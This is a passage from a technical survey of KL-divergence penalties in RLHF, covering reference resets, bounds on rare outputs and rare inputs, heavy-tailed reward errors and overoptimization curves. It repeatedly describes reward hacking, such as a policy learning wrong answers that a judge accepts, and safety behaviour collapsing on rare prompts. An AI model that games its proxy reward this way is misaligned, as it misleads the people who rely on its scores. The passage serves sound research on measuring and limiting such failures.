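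Their own experiments on GSM8K support both keeping and dropping the penalty. When a rule checked the answers, the half-billion-parameter model reached 44.2% with a penalty and 52.1% without one, while a model three times larger did about equally well either way. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with a penalty but fell to 1.9% without one, because the policy had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

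The penalty can also stabilize training on old samples. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from a policy up to 20 updates behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it, with a β of only 0.005. For a reward between 0 and 1, the limit of 1/β would be 200 nats even if the gradients were exact, which is too loose to be a meaningful guarantee.

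Lambert notes that developers often run PPO and GRPO with a single gradient step per batch, in which case clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint. The DAPO recipe, by contrast, takes 16 steps per batch. If developers take a single step and also drop the penalty, nothing in the objective limits divergence. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how soon the reward stops improving.

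### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but replace the reference with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps, so that the measured KL returns to zero and training can continue. This brings back the accumulation of changes that the fixed reference was supposed to prevent, but in larger steps, one for each replacement.

Ackermann and colleagues work out how much it brings back. If training reaches the optimum at every stage, the first stage multiplies the reference's probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages

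policy(y) ∝ reference(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

where the reference is the original one. This is exactly the optimum for a single run with a penalty of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long run at β = 0.06, and the limit of 1/β on the total KL grows to k/β. A developer who reports only β and the KL since the last reset has left out most of the change.

They tested the equivalence by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one, trained on its judgments, served as the proxy. At the point where the two runs should have matched, their proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. In three of the four models tested, resets raised the share of summaries that the large reward model scored above a human-written one from 62% to 78%, from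 69% to 76% and from 54% to 70%. The fourth stayed at about 82%. Lowering β in stages while keeping the original reference model also helped, but less than resets did.

The paper's explanation is that the result depends on the path training takes. Late in each stage, the policy settles into a region where small changes to its parameters barely affect the proxy reward, and the proxy is more accurate there. The next stage starts from that region and stays near it. The mismatch could also arise because the equivalence assumes that every stage converges, which is rare in real runs, and that training follows the gradient of KL(new‖reference), whereas these runs put the penalty in the loss.

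In either case, the result qualifies the finding of Gao and colleagues, who varied the penalty and found that the KL from the initial policy was enough to predict the true reward. In the summarization runs by Ackermann and colleagues, policies trained with resets had a higher true reward than policies at the same KL trained with a fixed reference, at every β they tried.

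## What a small average divergence permits on rare outputs and rare inputs

The KL totals in the previous section describe a policy's responses as a whole, but many safety concerns involve only a small part of them, such as an output the model should almost never produce or its response to a kind of request it almost never receives. A limit on KL restricts rare outputs, though less than its size suggests. A limit on KL averaged over prompts barely restricts the response to a rare input.

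### Rare outputs

At 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality lets the probability of any event change by 0.22, however rare the event was. The data-processing inequality gives a sharper limit for rare events. Sort all possible responses into two groups, those that contain a certain output and those that don't. The KL between the new and old probabilities of the two groups cannot exceed the KL between the full distributions. If the output has probability q under the reference model and p under the new policy, then

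p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(new‖reference)

Suppose an output has probability q = one in a million under the old policy and p under the new one, and the KL limit is 0.1 nats. At p = 1%, the term p ln(p/q) is 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.092 and the term (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is about −0.010, so the total of 0.082 is within the limit. At p = 1.2%, the total is 0.101, slightly over the limit. The output's probability can therefore rise by a factor of about 12,000, to just under 1.2%.

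A policy can reach this limit by multiplying the probability of every response that contains the output by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so by the chain rule the full KL equals the KL computed from the two groups' total probabilities.

Safety-trained models do have harmful outputs this rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests. They also note that a model that receives a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, produces about one harmful output a day. At a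 billion queries a day, the rise from one in a million to 1.2% would increase the number of harmful outputs from 1,000 a day to about 12 million.

The limit is much weaker for KL(old‖new), the direction that TRPO uses:

| Old probability of the output | Highest new probability, KL(new‖old) = 0.1 | Highest new probability, KL(old‖new) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.68% | 9.5% |
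| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 12.8% |

The columns differ because each direction weights the log ratios by a different policy's probabilities. KL(new‖old) uses the new policy's probabilities, so an output that now makes up 1% of responses contributes 1% of its very large log ratio. KL(old‖new) gives that output's log ratio almost no weight, because the old policy almost never produced it. The remaining term, −ln(1 − p), comes from the slight fall in the probability of everything else, and it is the same whether the output used to be rare or impossible.

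With KL(old‖new) limited to 0.01 nats per update, as in TRPO's experiments, an output's probability can rise from zero to 1.0% in one update, as the fatal action's did earlier. The next update can raise it to 3.1%.

Even in the stricter direction, an output's rarity under the reference gives only modest protection, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio of new to reference probability. Making an output a thousand times rarer under the reference lowers the limit on its new probability only from 1.2% to 0.68%. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that making an event with reference probability q certain requires a minimum divergence of −ln q nats, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event.

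### Two policies with the same KL

The same KL can be compatible with very different limits on the probability of a rare output. Best-of-n sampling is a useful comparison because its KL has the simple formula given in the previous section and derived here. For any response, let u be the probability that the reference model writes a response that scores no higher. For a single sample from the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the likelihood ratio of the new policy to the reference model. The KL is the average logarithm of this ratio under the new policy, or ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

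This formula assumes that scores are continuous. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the reference model is unlikely to write the same response twice among the n samples. Having no tied scores is not enough to make it nearly exact. For example, if the reference model chooses between two replies with equal probability, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so its KL never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is.

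Best-of-n can output a response only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's probability in a single sample. The same bound holds for any group of responses. (*Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states the general rule that the largest likelihood ratio over events equals the largest over single outcomes.) Best-of-1,000 sampling therefore keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million output below 0.1%, even if the reward model scores that output above everything else. Another policy with the same KL of 5.9 nats can produce it 48% of the time.

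| KL(new‖reference), nats | Matching best-of-n | One-in-a-million output under best-of-n, at most | Under any policy with this KL, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | n = 4 | 0.0004% | 6.3% |
| 1.84 | n = 16 | 0.0016% | 17% |
| 5.9 | n = 1,000 | 0.1% | 48% |
| 10.0 | n = 60,000 | 5.8% | 76% |

Best-of-1,000 sampling spreads the increase in likelihood over many responses, and about 86% of its outputs have a likelihood ratio between 135 and 1,000. A policy that makes a single output about 480,000 times more likely and everything else about half as likely has the same average log ratio.

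The logarithm of the largest ratio is also a divergence in the Rényi family, which includes KL. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it is never smaller than the KL, so capping the ratio also limits the KL. But the ratio can still be arbitrarily large when the KL is small.

The direction of the KL divergence matters here as well. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the KL in the opposite direction is at most n − 1 − ln n. For best-of-1,000, this bound is about 992 nats. It is so large because best-of-1,000 almost never outputs low-scoring responses that the reference model writes often.

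The last row of the table corresponds to a realistic amount of training. *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that OpenAI's RL runs on tasks such as summarization typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

### Rare inputs

The average KL over all traffic weights the KL within each class of inputs by that class's share of the traffic. KL is never negative, so the KL within a class is at most the overall average divided by the class's share. If the average is 0.01 nats and the class makes up one in 10,000 prompts, the KL within the class can be as high as 100 nats.

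That much divergence is enough to replace the response entirely. Going from complying with one request in a million to complying with all of them takes only 13.8 nats. With 100 nats, a policy could answer every request in the class with the same 140-token text, if the reference model gave each token a probability of one half. KLs of this size occur in practice. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports values from single digits to hundreds between small reasoning models and their baselines, depending on the training and the prompts.

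The overall rate of any behavior would still change by at most 0.0001, because only one prompt in 10,000 gets a different response. The table shows what happens to a one-in-a-million output when the whole average divergence of 0.01 nats comes from a single class.

| Share of traffic | KL within the class, nats | Highest probability of the output within the class | Resulting rate over all traffic |
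|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 9.5% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 76% | 0.076% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 0.01% |

The rarer a class of inputs is, the more behavior within it can change and the less that change affects overall traffic. To keep the output below 1% within the rarest class, the average divergence over all traffic would have to be below 0.0000082 nats, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in sampled estimates.

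Some kinds of input that matter for safety are about this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The post also reports that, after OpenAI worked to improve how the model handles such conversations, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of cases on a set of more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version.

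If those scores come from ordinary samples, the two-outcome bound implies a KL(new‖old) of at least 0.95 nats on the test conversations. If the responses to that 0.01% of messages changed by this minimum amount and no others changed, the average over all traffic would be about 0.0001 nats. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, so typical conversations probably changed less. A limit on the average would allow this repair, but it would also allow a change of the same size in the other direction.

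### Averages and extremes

No formula can turn an average KL into a limit on the maximum. Li and colleagues' proof uses the example at the end of the first section, where the maximum is always 1 nat. Strictly, that example leaves open a formula whose limit is never below 1 nat. To rule that out as well, suppose the policies differ by M nats in a context with probability d/M and are identical elsewhere. The sequence-level KL is then d for any M, but the maximum is M, which can be arbitrarily large.

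Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove a similar result about how many prompts can change a lot. For a set of safety prompts, each with a desired response such as a refusal, they measure how far training lowers the log probability of that response. Suppose the average fall may be at most μ, and a fall of more than τ on any prompt is unacceptable. The fall can still exceed τ on a fraction α of the prompts whenever ατ is less than μ. The proof uses a case where the log probability falls by slightly more than τ on that fraction and stays the same on the other prompts, with the excess over τ small enough to keep the average within μ.

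An average divergence of 0.1 nats, for example, allows the log-probability of the desired response to fall by 5 nats on nearly 2% of the prompts, making it about 150 times less likely. Testing only on safety prompts does not remove the problem, because large drops can still occur on a small share of them.

If the average drop across prompts is μ, Markov's inequality implies that at most a fraction μ/τ of prompts can have a drop of τ or more, so the construction in the proof is close to the worst case. The average therefore limits the product of a change's frequency and its size.

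Markov's inequality applies only to quantities that are never negative. True KL is never negative on any prompt, but a change in log probability can be positive or negative, so gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. If log probability rises by 1 nat for 99% of refusals and falls by 100 nats for the other 1%, the average falls by only 0.01 nats.

### Which prompts the average covers

An average KL applies only to the prompts and context that developers used to calculate it. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested a model in a different context from the one they trained it in. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to respond more safely, and each training request came with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. They tested the model without this prompt, since people who download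 an open model may not use one.

In one run, Latif and colleagues used GRPO with a KL penalty toward the starting model, and the logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. They explain that a limit on the average KL of whole responses would limit the change in the unsafe rate to √(KL/2), but only for the same prompts and context. The logged KL came from training conversations that included a system prompt, so it gives no limit for conversations without that prompt. The policy's behavior could change completely in those conversations even if it stayed almost the same when the prompt was present.

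The logged KL would guarantee little even with the system prompt. Responses averaged about 750 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token is roughly 1.4 nats per response, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the unsafe rate to change by up to 84 percentage points. Without the system prompt, the unsafe rate in fact fell only from 15.4% to 15.3%, but the logged KL could not have shown this in advance.

A small update can affect some prompts much more than others because the KL divergence on a set of prompts is roughly a quadratic function of the parameter changes when those changes are small, and the coefficients differ between sets. Suppose that changing two parameters by a and b produces a KL of 50a² on the training prompts and 50b² on the safety prompts. An update with a = 0.01 and b = 0.3 then has a KL of 0.005 nats on the training prompts and 4.5 nats on the safety prompts.

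Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when they define safety loss in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If the original model behaves exactly as its developers want, the loss equals KL(old‖new) averaged over the safety prompts, which may be very different from the fine-tuning prompts.

The mix of prompts can also change after training. If a class of prompts with a KL of 100 nats grows from one in 10,000 prompts to one in ten, for instance because attackers have discovered it, its contribution to the average rises from 0.01 to 10 nats without any change to the policy. An average over one set of phrasings may also be a poor guide to others. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

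### When the worst case is likely

These results show what a KL limit permits, but training may seldom produce such extreme cases. A neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so it can't adjust its response to each prompt independently, and training usually changes those parameters gradually. Changing the response to one rare request by 100 nats without changing the others could be difficult.

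In a simple version of this argument, Springer and colleagues suppose that safety depends strongly on only 1,000 directions in the parameter space of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. If an update pointed in a random direction, less than a millionth of its squared length would lie along those 1,000. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task should then almost never damage safety.

They reject this conclusion, partly because other researchers have seen refusals decline after fine-tuning on harmless data. They argue that even if the first training steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the training loss can bend the path toward them. Movement along those directions then grows with the square of training time, and the safety loss with the fourth power, at least early in training.

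The theorem assumes that the curvature bends the path this way, so it cannot establish how often that happens. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the relevant curvature still takes too much computation. They found that fine-tuning on harmful data, or on bad medical or financial advice, generally moved the parameters further along the sensitive directions than harmless data did. This pattern was clear when they trained all the parameters, but not with LoRA, which uses less computation because it trains only a small add-on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise concludes that the change in refusals depends on both how sensitive these directions are and how much of the update lies along them.

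Shared parameters can also make it easier for an update to change behavior greatly on a rare class of inputs. A model that refuses harmful requests must already distinguish them from ordinary ones, and an update that weakens this distinction affects harmful requests far more than others. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behavior but left its other abilities intact, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect.

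For rare outputs, the reward largely determines whether training approaches the limit. The policy that makes an output as common as possible for a given KL(new‖reference) has the same form as the RLHF optimum for a reward of 1 on that output and 0 on everything else. With a β of about 0.106, this optimum raises the probability of a one-in-a-million output to the 1.2% calculated above, at a KL of 0.1 nats. Successful training would therefore produce the worst case if the reward model strongly overvalued a rare output.

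Training also has to sample that output before it can reinforce it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that the expected reinforcement of a token in GRPO is proportional to its current probability. A run that samples 300,000 responses has only a 26% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output at least once. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that when correct answers were unlikely under the base model, RL tended to make them even less likely.

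Evidence from reasoning tasks suggests that this restriction is strong. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after RL, giving them up to thousands of attempts at each question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Training was much better at amplifying answers that were already fairly common. On difficult graph-coloring problems, ProRL raised success on the first attempt from 12% to 96%. The rare correct answers failed to spread even though training would have rewarded them.

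Rare inputs don't have this protection, because an update can change the response to a request that never appears in training. Ordinary training is most likely to cause a large change when the training data include no prompts of the rare kind and an update alters something the response to them depends on, such as the model's general willingness to comply. The reward then does nothing to preserve the old response, and neither the KL penalty nor clipping measures the change. Developers can also cause such a change deliberately by training on examples of the rare kind, as OpenAI did for mental health conversations, and so can anyone else with access to the model's parameters.

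## High proxy reward within a small KL budget

A KL budget allows many changes to a policy, and training tends to produce the ones that add the most proxy reward per nat. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, while the true reward is the quality the designers want. If the proxy greatly overrates some rare responses, making them more common can raise the score with the least KL divergence.

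The RLHF optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). A response that the proxy overrates by 5β therefore becomes e⁵ ≈ 148 times more common, relative to correctly rated responses, than it would be under its true reward.

Whether an error is worth exploiting depends on its size and on how rare the response is. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An argument that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* limits how far a KL of K nats can raise their average. For any function f of the response,

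E_new[f] ≤ KL(new‖reference) + ln E_reference[exp(f)]

Let f be t times the reward minus its reference average. The last term is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t shows that the average reward can rise by at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K).

With σ = 1 and a KL of 0.082 nats, ordinary improvement can raise the average proxy reward by at most 0.40. With the same KL, a one-in-a-million output could instead rise to 1% of responses. This adds 0.1 to the average if the proxy scores that output 10 points above average, but 1.0 if it scores it 100 points above, which is more than ordinary improvement could add.

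### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when such large errors are too common. Suppose the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The paper proves that, for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy then has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL(new‖reference) below the limit.

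The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. Those rewards are all larger than t, so the average rises by about c or more. If the original probability of exceeding t was F(t), the KL is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / F(t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. The table shows the results for two distributions with c = 10. The average rises by about 15 in every row for the power law, F(t) = 1/t³, and by 10 for the exponential, F(t) = exp(−t).

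| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with a power-law tail, nats | KL with an exponential tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the new probability is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the power-law average grows without limit as t grows, while the KL still falls to zero. With the exponential tail, the largest gain any policy can achieve is 0.52 at 0.1 nats and 0.15 at 0.01 nats, and it falls to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain also vanishes with the KL for every other light-tailed distribution.

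The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. As with the rare outputs in the previous section, multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by the same factor keeps the KL between the policies no larger than the KL calculated from the rewards alone.

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at such a small KL, so the policy has an enormous proxy reward and a true reward no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" overstates the result, because the training is wasted but leaves the policy not much worse than before. If harm is heavy-tailed, however, the same theorem applied to harm instead of reward allows unlimited expected harm at a vanishing KL.

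A light-tailed error does not by itself make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and they give an example of how the proxy can fail without it. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy matches it exactly, except that the proxy adds normal noise with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but nearly all the responses with extremely high proxy scores are mediocre ones that received large positive noise.

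To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Only the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but a policy that wrote the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points.

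This makes the extreme failure unlikely for these two models. A budget of 0.1 nats can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-million response to 1.2%, and a sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about responses that rare. But to lift the average by one standard deviation at a frequency of 1.2%, a response would have to score about 83 standard deviations above average, and the search found no scores close to that. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, though, and other rewards may have heavier tails, as trading profits do. The problem can't occur with a bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

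Even with heavy tails, training may not end at one of these policies, because many other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. They worry more about runs that hold the KL at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score without using more KL by making rare exploits more extreme.

### Overoptimization curves

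Gao and colleagues had already measured how true reward changes as the KL grows. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and they used its preferences to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and fitted curves to the true reward. With d = √KL(new‖initial) and fitted constants a and b, the gains were

Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

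Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Under these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and RL at about 7.4 times. The best-of-n formula, fitted to data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher true reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion.

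The curves offer little guidance on very small budgets. The RL formula has an infinite slope at zero, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response over a human one. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL.

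Aouad and colleagues explain the initial rise with the square root of the KL, which matches the σ√(2K) limit above. They also derive a limit from the amount of preference data. Human comparisons contain no information about responses that nobody compared, so M comparisons let a policy choose among at most 2M rated responses. If a fraction p of those are suitable for a given prompt, and true rewards are independent and normal, the gain is at most

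σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The useful KL budget is therefore about ln(pM) nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to it.

The tests used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not a policy trained with RL.

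The theory explains why true reward rises and then levels off, but not why it falls. Heavy tails could explain the fall, but the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails. They think true reward more likely falls because the errors are not independent of quality, meaning that text that exploits a flaw in the proxy also tends to be bad.

### When the reference model is an imitator

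The reference model can also be part of the problem. It has usually learned to predict what people write, and as the first section explained, staying close to such a model in KL doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Cohen and colleagues show that in unfamiliar situations, a policy can stay close to the model yet differ enough from the people to earn nearly the maximum reward. Their theorem has three main premises.

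- **A Bayesian imitator.** The reference model averages the predictions of every possible computer program. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and the weights then change according to how well each program predicts the actions of trusted people.
- **A novel situation.** Something has just happened that never happened before in the system's history.
- **A simple event.** A short program can recognize the new event. The limit on the KL is also smaller if a short program can compute the reward.

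For any target below the highest achievable reward, there is then a policy that exceeds the target with only a small KL from the imitator. (The theorem measures reward by the imitator's own predictions of how the world will respond.)

The proof pairs every program in the mixture with a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Suppose this takes Δ extra bits of code. The variants start with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the originals, and this ratio stays the same until the event because their predictions are identical. Once the event occurs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). A policy that follows this behavior therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead, which gives a looser limit.)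 With 20 extra bits, the limit is about 14 nats in total, however long the system keeps running.

More training data hardly raises the limit on the KL, and does so only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They conclude that the largest safe KL budget would grow just as slowly.

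Limiting TV instead of KL would be worse. A policy that maximizes reward within a TV limit provably raises the probability of only the highest-reward actions, even when the reference is the trusted person's exact policy. A TV limit of 0.01 could allow such an action 1% of the time even if the person would never take it, whereas any finite limit on KL(new‖reference) would rule that action out.

To see whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction tuning, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. They had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

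With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to write nothing. The student responded with silence, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages, and after that silence was the likely continuation even under the original model. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between messages, which left room for more messages. With 10 nats, it shifted toward silence too but could not stay silent throughout.

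GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the teacher that training had changed less.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original vs. 20-nat teacher | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| Original vs. 10-nat teacher | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 10-nat vs. 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

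Making the conversation longer without raising the total KL budget lowered the average KL per token but did not make the change in behavior smaller. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

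These budgets are not small by the standards of the previous section, where 10 nats allowed a one-in-a-million output 76% of the time. The experiment is better evidence of how a policy uses its budget than of how little it needs. Cohen and colleagues also say that it does not directly confirm the theorem, which concerns an idealized imitator that nobody could build. Silence was a simple behavior, but not because it earned a high reward, so the experiment leaves untested their claim that the best-rewarded behavior tends to be simple. (As a remedy, they propose a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.)

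### Similar actions, different situations

When a system acts over many steps, small changes to its actions can lead it into very different situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained controller gave only slightly less insulin in each situation, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

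As a simplified example, suppose each dose varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and an update lowers the average dose by 0.1 units. The KL is only 0.005 nats per dose. If the shortfall accumulates, the patient is 100 units short on average after 1,000 doses, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 32 units. The TV between the old and new totals is 0.89. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the KL over all 1,000 doses is 5 nats, although the per-dose average is small.

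Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalizing the difference in occupancy, which is how often a policy encounters each situation and takes each action there. Their theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions of the reference policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

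Here the χ² divergence is the average likelihood ratio of occupancies under the new policy, minus 1. The square root limits how much of the proxy gain could come from the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward. They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide such a guarantee.

χ² is much more sensitive than KL to rare behavior. Raising something from one in a million to 1% takes 0.082 nats of KL, but gives a χ² of about 100. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 6 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any true improvement.

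The experiments compared penalties in four simulated tasks. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) at each method's best penalty strength.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
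| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse in every task, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it left almost no improvement over the reference policy. Occupancy penalties allowed more improvement, but they require a second network to estimate the divergence. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers normally can't measure.

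For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, because the prompt is the only situation it faces. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where an agent's actions affect what it encounters next.

### The size and direction of the change

KL penalties often reduce reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises at the expense of the true one. They did so in the simulated tasks and in summarization. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger model to judge how often its summaries beat human ones. Before RL, the smaller model's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

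| Reward model | KL penalty | KL from reference, nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Xu and colleagues made the pessimistic reward model by repeatedly letting the current version choose the best of 64 summaries, then training it to score its own choices lower while still agreeing with the human preference data. This removed much of the overrating that best-of-n or RL would otherwise exploit. A policy trained on the pessimistic model, 114 nats from the reference, did slightly better than one trained on the ordinary model, at 9.2 nats. They conclude that the ordinary reward model was at fault, and that the KL penalty can rule out good policies merely because they are far from the reference.

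The direction of a policy change also matters. Gao and colleagues noted that some changes increase KL without affecting either reward, while a well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to control the direction of the policy's change by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the proxy reward's steepness with respect to the parameters. Their work on resets had linked flat regions of the proxy reward to greater accuracy. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the comparison responses 44.2% of the time with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the steepness penalty. When a small language model judged math answers, true accuracy reached 67.8% with the steepness penalty and 55.5% with the KL penalty. The steepness penalty doesn't help if the proxy is wrong across a broad, flat region.

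Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked how reliable the reward model's rating of each response was. They calculated the smallest change to the model's last layer that would switch the rating from better than average to worse, or the reverse. Training then gave less weight to ratings that a small change would switch, and reversed those that needed the least change.

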